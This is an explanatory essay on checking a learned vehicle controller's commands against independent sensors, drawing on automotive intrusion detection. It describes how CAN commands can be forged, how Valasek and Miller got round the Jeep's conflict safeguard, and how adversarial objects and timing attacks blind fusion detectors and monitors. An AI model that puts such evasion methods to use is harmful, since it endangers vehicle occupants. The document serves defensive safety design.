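# Checking a Learned Vehicle Controller's Commands Against Independent Sensors: What Automotive Intrusion Detection Offers

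## Vehicle networks, intrusion detection and learned controllers

Automotive intrusion detection monitors traffic on a vehicle's internal network for signs of attack. Many methods examine the form and timing of messages. Others, called plausibility checks, test whether a command or reading is consistent with other sensor readings and the laws of motion. For example, a speed signal that jumps by 40 km/h in a tenth of a second is false regardless of its source.

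The same kind of test might also help check a learned controller, a trained neural network that produces a vehicle's steering and braking commands or the path it follows. Nobody wrote down the rule that such a network follows, so its faults are hard to find by inspection. A monitor, a separate component that checks the controller's commands while the vehicle drives, therefore needs something else to compare them against, and independent sensors are an obvious source. How well this works depends on details of both intrusion detection and learned controllers, starting with the in-vehicle network that carries the commands.

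### How a command reaches the steering

Small computers called electronic control units (ECUs) run most functions of a modern car, from the brakes to the door locks. *Cyberattacks and Countermeasures for In-Vehicle Networks* (Aliwa, Perera and colleagues, 2020) puts their number at around 70 per car. Most ECUs exchange readings and commands over the Controller Area Network (CAN bus), a shared pair of wires with a common message format. Bosch developed it in the 1980s, when the separate cables between ECUs had become unmanageable.

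Take a lane-keeping assistant that wants to nudge the car back towards the middle of its lane.

1. The assistant's ECU works out from the camera image that the car is drifting, and computes a corrective steering torque.
2. It writes that number into a CAN message. The data field holds at most 8 bytes. In front of it stands an identifier of 11 or 29 bits, which marks what the message is about and how urgent it is.
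3. It waits until the bus is idle and sends the message bit by bit. If another ECU starts at the same moment, the identifiers settle the matter: a 0 overrides a 1 on the wires, so the ECU that sent the 1 stops and tries again later. Low identifiers therefore win.
4. Every ECU on the bus receives the message and tests its checksum. Each then keeps or ignores the message according to the identifier.
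5. The power-steering ECU recognises the identifier, unpacks the torque value and drives the electric motor that turns the wheels. That motor is the actuator.

Nothing in this sequence identifies the message's sender to the power-steering ECU. Classic CAN has no field for a sender's address. By convention only one ECU uses a given identifier, and receivers rely on this, but the protocol does not enforce it, so any ECU on the bus can send a message under any identifier. The checksum does not help either, because it is designed to detect bits flipped by electrical noise, and a forger can compute a correct one.

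A cryptographic proof of origin would close the gap, but the main obstacle is that CAN messages have little room for one. *SoK* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 150 papers on CAN attacks and defences, describes schemes that spread the data and the proof over several messages, which adds traffic to the bus, and others that hide the proof in spare fields. It also finds that most of CAN's weaknesses carry over to three newer vehicle networks, because they arise from using a single shared channel or from characteristics of vehicles in general. Replacing CAN would therefore not by itself make a received command trustworthy.

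### The 2015 Jeep Cherokee attack

The best-known demonstration of the problem is *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015). The two security researchers took control of some physical functions of an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee over its cellular connection, and reported that the attack worked at any distance within the United States. They got in through the radio, which the manufacturer had connected to both of the car's CAN buses, including the one that served the steering, the brakes and the forward-facing camera. Breaking into the radio did not give them direct access to the buses, so they also had to alter the software of a second chip inside it before they could send their own CAN messages.

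Attackers could reach the steering because convenience features such as automatic parking and lane keeping only work if the steering ECU accepts commands over the bus. An ECU that accepts commands from the parking module will accept the same message from any other sender. A learned controller that commands the steering electronically depends on the same kind of access.

The Jeep's response to contradictory messages matters more for the present subject. In a Toyota Prius that Valasek and Miller had tested earlier, the genuine collision-prevention unit kept reporting that no braking was needed while they flooded the bus with requests to brake, and the brake ECU followed whichever message arrived more often. The Jeep's brake ECU instead detected the conflict and switched collision prevention off. The Jeep's parking assistance shut down in the same way. To turn the steering wheel fully, Valasek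 and Miller first had to silence the genuine sender with a diagnostic function that the car permitted only at low speed. The steering then followed their messages, because the safeguard worked only while genuine messages kept arriving. In August 2016 the pair presented a way around the low-speed restriction as well, and Fiat Chrysler replied that the new work opened no new remote route into the car.

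Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles on 24 July 2015. Valasek and Miller call the recall voluntary, but Matthews (2015), in *Jeep Hack*, relayed a report that the company acted under government pressure. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities, warned that the flaw behind the recall could cause serious or fatal injury.

### Eight kinds of check

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that monitors network traffic or a device for signs of attack and reports them. *A structured approach to anomaly detection for in-vehicle networks* (Müter, Groll and Freiling, 2010), published five years before the Jeep attack, sorts the checks an IDS can run on a vehicle bus into eight kinds. The paper calls these checks "sensors", though each is a software test that takes no measurements of its own.

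| Check | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Format ("formality" in the paper) | Do the message's length, fields and checksum follow the rules? |
| Location | May this message appear on this particular bus? |
| Range | Does the value lie within the limits set for it? |
| Frequency | Do messages of this kind arrive at the expected rate? |
| Correlation | Do related messages on different buses appear together as specified? |
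| Protocol | Do multi-step exchanges, such as a challenge and its response, run in the right order? |
| Plausibility | Can the value follow from the values before it? |
| Consistency | Do redundant sources of the same information agree? |

Six of the eight checks can run without information about what the car is doing. The format, location, frequency, correlation and protocol checks compare traffic with the network's specification. The range check compares the value in a message with fixed limits, so it accepts a request for full steering lock both in a car park and at 120 km/h.

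Plausibility and consistency concern what a message means, treating its content as a physical quantity of a moving car. Müter and colleagues apply "plausibility" only to a single signal. Together with the range limit, it covers whether a value is possible and whether it could have changed that fast. Özdemir, İşyapar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Anomaly Detection in In-Vehicle Networks*, give the standard example: two successive speed readings, each within the car's limits, that imply an acceleration the car cannot achieve. With invented numbers, a jump from 50 to 90 km/h in 0.1 s implies an acceleration of 111 m/s², more than eleven times that of gravity, while ordinary tyres can manage only about the acceleration of gravity.

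The consistency test in the same scheme compares a value with a second source. A false speed that rises slowly passes the rate-of-change test, but it will disagree with an independent speed measurement as long as that measurement is sound. Many engineers would call both tests plausibility checks, and from here on the term covers both.

### Injected messages and false values

An attacker on the bus can send the steering ECU a wrong value in two ways, and detectors that work against one may be useless against the other. In the first, which Serag and colleagues call impersonation, a compromised ECU sends a message under another ECU's identifier. This injected message does not belong in the traffic, whatever value it carries. In the second, which they call fake data fabrication, the attacker controls the ECU that is supposed to send the message and changes the value inside it.

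The two messages can be identical bit for bit, but the evidence around them differs. An injected message usually arrives on top of the genuine ones, so the rate goes up or the intervals become irregular. It also comes from different hardware, which puts a slightly different voltage on the wires and has a different clock drift. Serag and colleagues judge that some detectors built on these physical traits are now reliable enough to trigger the destruction of a suspect message during transmission.

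A false value leaves none of those traces. The right ECU sends it at the right time and with its usual voltage, and a cryptographic proof of origin would also be valid, so only the content is left to examine. A broken or tampered sensor can produce a false value through a healthy ECU, without an intruder on the network. A learned controller's wrong commands also come from the rightful sender in a valid format, so a check on the controller has to establish whether their content is right.

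Examining message content is harder. Researchers have tried comparing different types of sensor, inferring the vehicle's state, and training classifiers on recorded traffic. Serag and colleagues write that these methods have had "various levels of success" but that their coverage is limited, because judging whether a value is plausible often requires a physical model of the whole car, with a great many variables.

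Manufacturers also keep the meaning of their CAN messages secret. Özdemir and colleagues surveyed 85 papers and found that most published detectors therefore work directly on the raw encoding. Such a detector can learn that a bit pattern is unusual, but it cannot apply the laws of motion to a number without knowing whether the number is a speed or a torque. A manufacturer building a monitor for its own car has the message definitions and avoids this problem, though it still has to model the car. Either way, good scores for detectors of injected traffic are weak evidence that a monitor of commands will work.

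### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires

Many countries require by law that attacks on vehicles be detected. *UN Regulation No. 155*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2025), sets cybersecurity conditions for type approval, which a new type of vehicle needs before it can be sold. It covers cars, vans, lorries, buses, trailers and motorcycles if they contain at least one electronic control unit (ECU).

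The central provision, paragraph 7.3.7, requires the manufacturer to implement measures to "detect and prevent cyber-attacks against vehicles of the vehicle type". These measures must also support the manufacturer's own monitoring of threats, vulnerabilities and attacks, and provide data for forensic analysis of attempted or successful attacks. Other paragraphs require the monitoring to include vehicles after their first registration and to be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs. The manufacturer must report the outcome to the authority at least once a year.

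Paragraph 7.3.7 does not prescribe a method, such as an IDS on the CAN bus, or set a minimum detection rate or a maximum false alarm rate. An annex lists threats and matching mitigations. For malicious internal messages, such as those on CAN, detection measures "should be considered", whereas the annex uses "shall" for many other threats.

The annex also comes close to the plausibility check. For falsified driving data, such as speed or direction, UNECE notes that correlating data from different sources could mitigate attacks on sensors or transmitted data. This is essentially the consistency check of 2010. The list of threats includes a false value produced by purely physical means, where someone holds a magnet to the gearbox sensor and a healthy ECU passes on the wrong reading.

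The requirements in paragraph 7.3.7 all concern cyber-attacks. They do not require a manufacturer to detect a neural network braking for a shadow when no attacker is involved. Compliance with the regulation is therefore weak evidence that a vehicle has a monitor for its learned controller.

### From a written control law to a learned controller

A conventional driving function follows a control law, a formula that an engineer chose and wrote down. A simple one for lane keeping is

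$$\delta = -k_y\, e_y - k_\psi\, e_\psi$$

where $\delta$ is the steering angle, $e_y$ the distance of the car from the lane centre, $e_\psi$ the angle between the car and the lane, and $k_y$ and $k_\psi$ two fixed constants. Suppose $k_y$ is 0.05 radians per metre and $k_\psi$ is 0.5. A car 0.2 m to the left of centre, pointing 0.02 radians further left, should then steer 0.02 radians to the right, a little over one degree. Anyone with the formula and the two measurements can recompute that answer. If the bus carries a request for 0.2 radians, something is wrong, and no one needs to understand driving to see it.

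A learned controller has no such formula. Its designers choose a network with many adjustable parameters and a training procedure that sets those parameters so that the outputs resemble recorded human driving or score well in simulation. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to June 2026, counts a driving system as end-to-end if its developers optimise the whole mapping from inputs to a driving action or motion plan as one learned system. The inputs may include camera images, laser or radar measurements, the car's own speed, a map and a route command. The output takes several forms, and the form matters a good deal for a monitor.

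**Networks that output controls.** The oldest form maps sensor data directly to steering and throttle. PilotNet, from 2016, mapped images from one front camera to a steering command. This approach takes the least engineering, but Guan and colleagues list weak interpretability and difficult safety checks among its drawbacks. The network replaces the whole right-hand side of the formula above. It need not contain any quantity that corresponds to $e_y$, so an observer sees only the input images and the output steering angle, with no intermediate value to compare against a measurement. The steering command is also hard to judge on its own because the same command can have different consequences at different speeds.

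Some networks output a path, either as a series of future positions or as a full trajectory with timing, and a separate tracking controller turns it into steering and braking. This has become the most common output in research. The network chooses where to go, but the tracking controller is often an ordinary control law that can be checked as easily as before. A path is also easier to inspect than a steering angle, since software can test it for collisions, for leaving the drivable area and for harsh manoeuvres before the car follows it. Guan and colleagues warn that the choice of tracking controller can hide weaknesses in the learned part. Some newer planners generate many candidate paths and then rank them, so they may generate a sensible path but rank a worse one above it.

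**Vision-language-action models** build on language models. They take images and text as input and produce a driving action or trajectory. Some also write out reasoning, for instance that a pedestrian is about to cross and the car should slow down. This text is a poor substitute for the missing control law, because the network generates it as one more output and nothing guarantees that the trajectory follows from it. Guan and colleagues name this mismatch between explanation and action as a main risk of the approach, along with delay and invented facts about the scene. They also distinguish between language used only in training, language used in planning on the road, and explanations that a model produces after the fact. Anyone designing a monitor that reads the text would have to know which of these it receives.

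In all three forms, unlike with a written law, more than one answer may be valid. The lane-keeping formula gives exactly one answer for each pair of measurements, but a car turning across oncoming traffic may reasonably wait, creep forward or go. Guan and colleagues point out that training a network to match a single recorded choice penalises the other valid ones. A monitor would make the same mistake if it computed its own preferred manoeuvre and raised an alarm at every departure from it.

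## Deciding what the check is asked to establish

A monitor can compare a command with several things, and a comparison that exposes one fault may miss another. The designer therefore has to decide what the check should establish before choosing sensors or thresholds.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stopped car 40 m ahead in the same lane. The learned controller commands an acceleration of 1 m/s². At that acceleration, the moving car would reach the stopped car in just under two seconds.

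### Four questions about one command

A monitor could try to answer any of these questions about the command:

1. Did it come from the right sender?
2. Did the vehicle respond as commanded?
3. Is it acceptable given what is around the car?
4. Is it what this controller would normally do?

The command passes the sender question. The controller's own ECU wrote the message, and nobody changed the number on the way.

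It passes the response question too. The motor delivers the extra torque, the accelerometer reads about 1 m/s², and half a second later the car is doing 20.5 m/s. *Context-Aware Anomaly Detection Using Vehicle Dynamics* (Chen, Shin and Dadras, 2024) describes a detector that makes this kind of comparison, testing whether the control inputs of a human or autonomous driver match the acceleration that follows. It treats weak acceleration on a steep hill as normal, because the slope explains it, but flags an engine that delivers the wrong torque. The detector models the vehicle's behaviour but not the driver's, so a car that speeds up smoothly towards an obstacle passes.

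The command fails the surroundings question because a car two seconds away from a stopped vehicle should not be gaining speed. A monitor with a reliable measurement of the gap can establish this without information about how the network works. Hard braking would pass, and a lane change might too if the next lane is free.

The behaviour question is less clear-cut because it depends on what this particular controller normally does. The command probably fails, since a controller fit for the road normally brakes for stopped cars. But if the training data contained few stationary vehicles, the network may routinely accelerate towards them, and an accurate prediction of its output would then be 1 m/s². A swerve around a ladder in the road, meanwhile, may be unlike anything the controller has done before and still be right. Detectors trained on a driver's commands test for normal behaviour, so they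 can pass unsafe commands and flag safe ones.

### Which question catches which fault

The same car could be in danger for other reasons. An intruder might forge the command to accelerate while the controller is commanding the car to brake. Or the controller might command braking at 6 m/s² while a failing brake actuator delivers only 2 m/s². If the fault is in the controller's output, the network may have misread a good camera image, or someone may have manipulated the input so that the network fails to detect the stopped car.

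| Fault | Right sender? | Did the vehicle respond? | Acceptable in these surroundings? | Normal for this controller? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged command | Catches it, if the forger lacks the sender's key | Usually misses it: the car carries out a forged command like any other | Catches it only if the forged command is dangerous at that moment | Often catches it: the forged value differs from the controller's usual output |
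| Failing actuator | Misses it: the command is genuine | Catches it: the measured motion differs from the commanded motion | Misses it: the command itself is fine | Misses it: the controller is working as usual |
| Controller errs on clean input | Misses it: the wrong command has the right sender | Misses it: the car carries out the wrong command correctly | Catches it, if the error breaks a limit and the monitor's sensors register the danger | Catches an unusual lapse, misses a mistake the controller makes every time |
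| Manipulated input deceives the controller | Misses it: the manipulation happens before the controller writes the message | Misses it: the car carries out the wrong command correctly | Catches a dangerous command, if the manipulation does not also affect the monitor's sensors | May catch it, but a prediction from the same manipulated input can repeat the error |

A check that compares a car's movements with those predicted by a model of the vehicle can miss forged commands. *Intrusion Detection and Localization for Networked Embedded Control Systems* (Lesi, Juliato et al., 2021) reports a simulated attack on a lane-keeping system. The attacker injected false steering commands at ten times the normal rate, and the car left its lane. The difference between the measured and predicted movement, called a residual, did not change, because the car was responding correctly to the commands it received.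 The attack showed clearly in another residual, which compared the commands on the network with the output of a model of the controller.

When Lesi and colleagues repeated the exercise on a test bench with a real electric motor, injected commands disturbed the residual for the motor's speed as well. The result presumably depends largely on which commands the detector feeds into its model of the machine, because a model that receives only the genuine commands cannot predict movement caused by the forged ones. This is why the table includes the word "usually".

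The test bench also shows how combining results can locate a fault. With no load on the motor, a disturbance in only the speed residual meant an attack inside the sensor's or the actuator's ECU, though the detector could not distinguish between the two. A disturbance in only the controller residual meant tampering inside the controller.

The answers to the four questions combine in a similar way. If the command is genuine but the vehicle responds wrongly, the fault is probably in the actuator or in the sensor that measured the response. If the command is genuine and the car carried it out correctly, but the command was unacceptable, the controller is suspect. It remains unclear whether the network misread a clean image or an attacker had manipulated the image. This difference hardly matters for the next two seconds, because the car has to brake either way, but it matters a great deal when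 choosing the monitor's sensors, because a manipulation that reaches the controller may reach them too.

### What message authentication proves

Message authentication is the usual remedy for forged commands. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024), from an industry partnership that sets common standards for vehicle software, describes how it works between ECUs:

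1. The sending ECU takes the data, an identifier for the message and a freshness value, such as a counter that changes from message to message.
2. It combines them with a secret key to compute a short code, and attaches the code to the message.
3. The receiving ECU, which holds the same key, repeats the computation and compares the two codes. If someone altered the data or replayed an old message, they will not match.

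One of the protocol's standard profiles uses 24 bits for the code and 8 bits for the freshness value, which together would fill half the data field of a classic CAN message. A forger without the key has about a 1 in 17 million chance of guessing the code on each attempt.

AUTOSAR writes that, with this protection in place, a received message "comes from the right ECU and has the correct value". The specification defines data integrity as the absence of unauthorised changes since an authorised source created, transmitted or stored the data, so the "correct" value is whatever value the sender sent. In the example, the code for 1 m/s² is valid because the controller's ECU computed it with the right key. If the network had commanded braking at 6 m/s² instead, the code for that value would have been just as valid.

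The same limit applies to wireless messages between vehicles. In an example from *SECREDAS* (2023), a bag of ice placed close to a car makes it broadcast a slippery-road warning in the middle of summer. The car can sign that warning properly, and every receiver can verify the signature. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022), which covers messages between vehicles and their surroundings, calls a message "spurious" if it has a proper signature but flawed content, and "bogus" if its signature is flawed. A receiver can reject bogus messages by checking their signatures, but it needs a plausibility check to catch spurious ones.

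Authentication does not always establish even who sent a message. Many schemes give a group of ECUs one shared key, because a CAN message goes to every ECU at once and separate keys for each pair would multiply the traffic. Serag and colleagues point out that an intruder who takes over one ECU in the group can impersonate all the others. They formally analysed CANsec and MACsec, two security extensions for newer vehicle networks, and found that both protect only against attackers who lack the key.

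Even if engineers solved all of this, the rightful sender could still transmit false data. Serag and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical ideal network in which every sender has its own protected channel, with encryption and fast removal of compromised members. Impersonation is impossible in this network, but nothing in its design ensures that the content of a message is true. No improvement in network security would therefore stop the command to accelerate in the example.

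### When the legitimate sender is the suspect

Most intrusion detection looks for an impostor by treating departures from the legitimate sender's behaviour as signs of attack. A monitor for a learned controller cannot use that behaviour as its standard, because it has to check the legitimate sender itself in its normal, untampered state.

Lesi and colleagues observe that even physics-based detectors commonly trusted the controller and ran alongside it, so an attacker who took over the controller's ECU could disable the detector too. Their own design drops that trust, which is a step towards what a learned controller needs, but it checks the controller against a model of its control law. In the motor test, the law was a standard formula with known constants, so the detector could treat any clear departure from it as an attack. This protects against tampering with a correct controller but doesn't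 help when an intact controller is wrong. A learned controller also has no written law to put in the model.

The training data in *CAHOOT* (Micale, Costantino and colleagues, 2022) reflect this assumption. The detector learned from simulated drives, some by a human and some by a pre-trained AI driver, while a simulated intruder sent false steering, throttle and brake values. Commands from either driver were labelled legitimate, and any combination that included an intruder's value different from the driver's was labelled hacked.

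Under that rule, the AI driver's command to accelerate at 1 m/s² toward the stopped vehicle would be labeled legitimate in the training data. If the intruder sent a command to brake at the same moment, that command would be labeled hacked, although it was the only one of the two that could prevent the crash. Because the labels record who sent a command, even a detector that reproduced them perfectly would not show whether the command was safe.

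### How far the methods carry over

One could object that this difference concerns only motives, because an attacker's false command and a network's mistake both conflict with the state of the world, and a test can detect that conflict without identifying its source. Micale and colleagues illustrate their detector with a driver who accelerates when a sensor has detected an obstacle ahead, which is almost the same as the example used here.

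Automotive security researchers have also worked for years on misbehaviour detection, which checks the data that legitimate senders transmit. Cars that exchange positions and speeds by radio need this check as well as keys, because the owner of a properly registered car can send false data. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016) explains that intrusion detection sorts traffic into benign and malicious, whereas misbehaviour detection sorts messages into correct and incorrect, depending on whether they reflect the real world. Misbehaviour need not be malicious; *A Survey on Machine Learning-based Misbehavior Detection Systems for 5G and Beyond* (2022) includes the case of a damaged GPS sensor that makes a car report the wrong position.

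So the objection is largely right about measurements. A test that detects a false speed works the same way whether an attacker, a loose wire or a software error caused it. The objection is also right about the vehicle's response, where the check compares the commanded motion with the measured one.

Intrusion detection is a much weaker model for checking the command itself. A position report states a fact, so another sensor can contradict it. Similarly, if a car ahead falsely reports that it is braking, a following car's radar can show that the report is wrong. But a command to accelerate at 1 m/s² is neither true nor false. The speed of 20 m/s, the gap of 40 m and the commanded acceleration are consistent with one another and with the laws of motion, yet they lead to a collision. To reject the command, a monitor must predict its consequences and have a limit on what is acceptable, and a test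 for false statements provides neither.

*CAHOOT* gives some reason to doubt that a detector will learn such limits on its own. When Micale and colleagues ranked the measurements by how well they separated legitimate from hacked commands, the steering and throttle/brake values made up 79% of the total score, and the distance and speed of nearby vehicles made up 0.5%. The ranking seems to score each measurement separately, so it may understate the value of combinations such as throttle together with distance. Still, the intruder's values were random, zero or copied from earlier driving, and a classifier can recognise many of those without using traffic data. The detector was also less accurate when the AI was driving (82.7%, against 97.25% for human drivers), which Micale and colleagues attribute to the AI's continuous and sudden corrections.

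The two settings also differ in what can happen after a failed check. The V2X survey notes that one implausible message will probably not count as misbehaviour, and that detection requires analysing a pattern of failures over time. Other cars can ignore a sender while the evidence builds up, and the system can eventually exclude it. The car in the example has less than two seconds to act, and it needs something else to drive it if it excludes its controller.

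## Choosing sensors that do not fail with the controller

Suppose the learned controller in the example commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² because its network failed to recognise the stopped car in the camera image. A monitor that takes its list of obstacles from the same network will also miss the car and pass the command. A monitor that reads an accelerometer does not depend on the network, but it cannot catch the error either, because an accelerometer gives the same reading whether or not a car is stopped 40 m ahead.

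A monitor therefore needs a sensor that does not share the failures that make the controller go wrong, and that measures the quantities that determine whether a command is wrong. In the example, those are the gap to the stopped car and the moving car's own speed.

Few sensors both measure what the check needs and fail independently of the controller's sensors. Motion sensors are plentiful and rarely fail for the same reasons as a camera, but they only measure the car itself. Far fewer sensors measure the surroundings, and the controller's designers usually want to use all of them as inputs. *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems* (Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues, 2020) uses "incomplete redundancy" for sensors that each supply only part of the required information. The designer then has to argue that together the sensors supply what the check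 needs.

### What each sensor can check

The surveys *Physical Invariant Based Attack Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Akowuah and Kong, 2021) and *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) describe what automotive sensors measure and how researchers have falsified their readings. *SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) adds examples for inertial sensors and satellite positioning.

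| Sensor | What it can check | What disturbs it | How an attacker can falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed | The car's speed, and whether it sped up or braked as commanded | Spinning or locked wheels | Interference at the wheel, which has made anti-lock brakes malfunction |
| Inertial (accelerometers, gyroscopes) | Acceleration and rate of turn | Vibration, slopes, slow drift | Sound waves |
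| Satellite position | Location, speed over the ground, time | Tunnels, tall buildings | Counterfeit satellite signals |
| Radar | Distance and closing speed of objects, even in fog and rain | Large metal plates on the road; coarse resolution | False radio signals |
| Lidar (ranging by laser pulses) | Distance and shape of objects | Heavy rain, dirt, low sun, objects that reflect little light | Laser light that adds or removes points; specially shaped objects |
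| Ultrasonic | Obstacles within a few metres | Dirt or ice on the sensor | Ultrasound from another source |
| Second camera | Lanes, signs, types of object | Darkness, glare, mud on the lens | Altered surfaces, projected light |

Only radar, lidar and the second camera can detect the stopped car in time. At 20 m/s, an ultrasonic sensor with a range of 5 m would detect it a quarter of a second before impact. Radar looks like the best match for this command because it measures distance and closing speed directly, and fairly simple software can compare them with a limit. Its coarse resolution is a drawback, though, because the monitor must also determine whether the stopped car is in the lane or parked beside it.

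### How independence is lost

Using a different type of sensor does not by itself make the monitor independent, because one event can still disable several components. Reliability engineers call this a common cause failure. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, analyses such failures in terms of root causes and coupling factors. If salt water corrodes a connector that carries the cables of two sensors, the corrosion is the root cause and the shared connector is the coupling factor.

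The most direct way for a monitor to fail with the controller is to share a sensor with it, and software can make this sharing hard to notice. A monitor may have its own radar but receive the data through the controller's tracking software, which discards echoes that the camera network does not confirm. The monitor then misses any object that the camera network misses. The monitor also depends on the controller if the radar's readings travel over the controller's bus, where a single compromised ECU can replace them or a faulty one can block them.

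If a shared power supply fails, both sensors can stop at once, but the monitor can treat the missing data as a fault. A calibration error gives no such warning. Khan, Islam and Hasan point out that combining camera and lidar data depends on a calibration matrix, the set of numbers that converts the position of a lidar point into a pixel in the camera image. If the controller and the monitor both use a matrix that is wrong by 3 degrees, they will agree on a position for the stopped car that is about 2 m too far to one side at a distance of 40 m, which could put it in the next lane.

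The shared clock is easy to overlook, but a monitor that uses timestamps to match radar readings with commands depends on it, as perception software does. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, left the camera images and lidar scans genuine but disturbed their timing, so that the software paired data from different moments. Delaying the lidar by a single frame cut a standard score for detecting cars by up to 88.5%. For a lidar that scans ten times a second, one frame is 0.1 s, in which the car in the example travels 2 m. Delaying the camera by three frames cut the accuracy of tracking cars by 73%. In a driving simulator, such misalignment led to collisions and unnecessary braking.

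Weather affects sensors of different types, and it can also cause repeated errors in one sensor. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) explain in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors Considering Dependent Failures* that low sun, a gust of rain or an object that reflects little light can cause errors in several measurement cycles in a row. Anyone who treats the cycles as independent may severely underestimate the chance of two successive errors. Ten lidar scans that show an empty road during a cloudburst are therefore much weaker evidence than ten scans taken in ten different situations.

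Separate training does not guarantee independence either. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...?*, found that neural networks doing the same vision task made correlated errors in at least some cases, even when they differed in training data, architecture and training. The errors remained correlated when training explicitly rewarded independence. A likely reason is that some images are inherently hard. A second camera with its own network is therefore one of the weaker choices for a monitor, although it protects against a cracked lens or a loose cable.

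### What a few shared failures cost

Suppose the controller and the monitor each fail once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is a situation in which the car needs a correct answer. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a million demands (1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other. The beta-factor model, which Rausand and Lundteigen cover, adds these shared failures to the coincidences among the rest:

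$$P_{\text{both}} = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

Here $p$ is the failure probability of each channel and $\beta$ is the fraction of failures that the channels share. With $p = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the shared term is 0.00005 and the coincidence term is about 0.0000009. Together they give about one joint failure in 20,000 demands, roughly fifty times as many as if the channels failed independently. The monitor therefore misses about one in 20 of the controller's failures, compared with one in 1,000 for an independent monitor.

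Nearly all of the total comes from the shared term, so making the sensors more reliable without addressing the shared causes would hardly help. Reducing the shared fraction to 1% would lower the rate to about one in 91,000, and reducing it to 0.1% would lower it to about one in 500,000. But a fraction of 0.1% is very hard to confirm by testing, because it would take a million demands to produce 1,000 failures of one channel, and on average only one of those would be shared.

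*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (Weast, 2020), written at Intel, sets a goal of 10⁷ hours of driving between dangerous sensing failures. Proving that for one system would take an impractical amount of driving. Weast therefore proposes two independent channels that each reach 10⁴ hours, which a fleet of 100 vehicles could demonstrate in a few months. Multiplying the two figures gives 10⁸ hours.

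With 5% of failures shared, the same two channels would fail together about once in 200,000 hours, which misses the goal by a factor of 50. They would meet it only if they shared fewer than one failure in 1,000. Testing each channel separately cannot show this, because measuring shared failures requires comparing the two channels' errors in the same situations. Weast's shortcut may still work, but it replaces the need for some reliability evidence with a need for evidence that the channels fail independently.

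### Consistency among existing sensors

Duplicate sensors cost money on every car. *Exploiting Consistency Among Heterogeneous Sensors for Vehicle Anomaly Detection* (Ganesan, Rao and Shin, 2017) tries to avoid that cost by using relationships between the sensors a car already has. Pressing the accelerator raises both engine speed and road speed, and turning the steering wheel makes the car rotate. If someone falsifies one of these signals, it should no longer be consistent with the others.

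The researchers used recordings of 108 drivers in 16 Honda Accords, covering more than 213,000 miles. The data included signals from the CAN bus and from a separate satellite and inertial unit. Some pairs of signals, such as the car's own speed signal and the satellite speed, matched almost perfectly on nearly every trip. Other pairs were much less stable. Within one trip, the correlation between throttle and engine speed ranged from about −0.5 to 0.9, depending on the 100-second window. Hills and tunnels can change such relationships. A car needs more throttle to accelerate uphill, and satellite speed becomes unreliable underground.

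Ganesan and colleagues therefore grouped the 100-second windows into clusters of similar driving and compared each new window with its own cluster. They tested this by altering a recorded speed signal so that it fell to 4 mph over 50 seconds. Without clusters, the deviation peaked at 4.59 standard deviations, barely above the peak of 4.48 in the same trip without an attack. With clusters, it reached 106.6 during the attack and never exceeded 3.05 in normal driving.

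That is a large improvement, but it comes from a single falsified signal in a recorded trip, and in a typical drive little more than half of the windows fitted any cluster. *Using Phone Sensors to Augment Vehicle Reliability* (Curran, Ganesan and colleagues, 2023) later argued that checks based only on a car's internal data remain unreliable because cars have little or no sensor redundancy, and proposed adding a phone's sensors.

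This approach gives a monitor a cheap way to verify the car's own speed, which almost every other check depends on. It cannot replace a measurement of the gap, and its 100-second windows are far too long to catch a danger that develops in two seconds.

### Tests that misled several sensors at once

Many cars use sensor fusion, which combines camera, lidar and sometimes radar data into one picture of the surroundings. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) notes that fusion should in principle resist attacks better than a single sensor, provided that an attacker cannot mislead all the sensors at once, but challenges that assumption with 3D-printed objects. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), this was the first physical attack to mislead camera and lidar together, and every fusion-based detector tested failed to detect the objects.

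*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to radar, using a real test car that drove towards another car. Normally, the lidar, camera and radar software detected the other car in 97%, 99% and 100% of frames. With two small adversarial objects in place, the figures fell to 4%, 7% and 0%.

Zhu and colleagues counted the other car as detected if any of the three sensors registered it, and in 90% of frames none did. A monitor that rejected a command whenever any sensor reported an obstacle would still have let through most commands to drive on. Detection improved only at close range, to 24% of frames within the last 10 m. When they fed the results into the planning software of Baidu Apollo, an open driving platform, the simulated car hit the other one in both scenes. The test was demanding because the attack assumed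 full knowledge of the perception system and a location of the attacker's choosing.

*AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) digitally inserted altered traffic cones into recorded camera and lidar data. One fusion detector missed the altered cone in 80.7% of the placements where it had found the unaltered cone, and another missed it in 100%. Each detector was tested with its own version of the altered cone, so the result does not show that one object would mislead a controller and a monitor that use different detectors.

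Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, did the reverse and added matching false evidence of a car or pedestrian to camera and lidar data. The detector accepted the phantom as real in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5%). They edited the data directly, so the result is better evidence about the detector than about how easily anyone could produce the effect on a road. Such a phantom would also defeat a monitor that accepts an obstacle as soon as two sensors agree on it, and could make the car brake for nothing.

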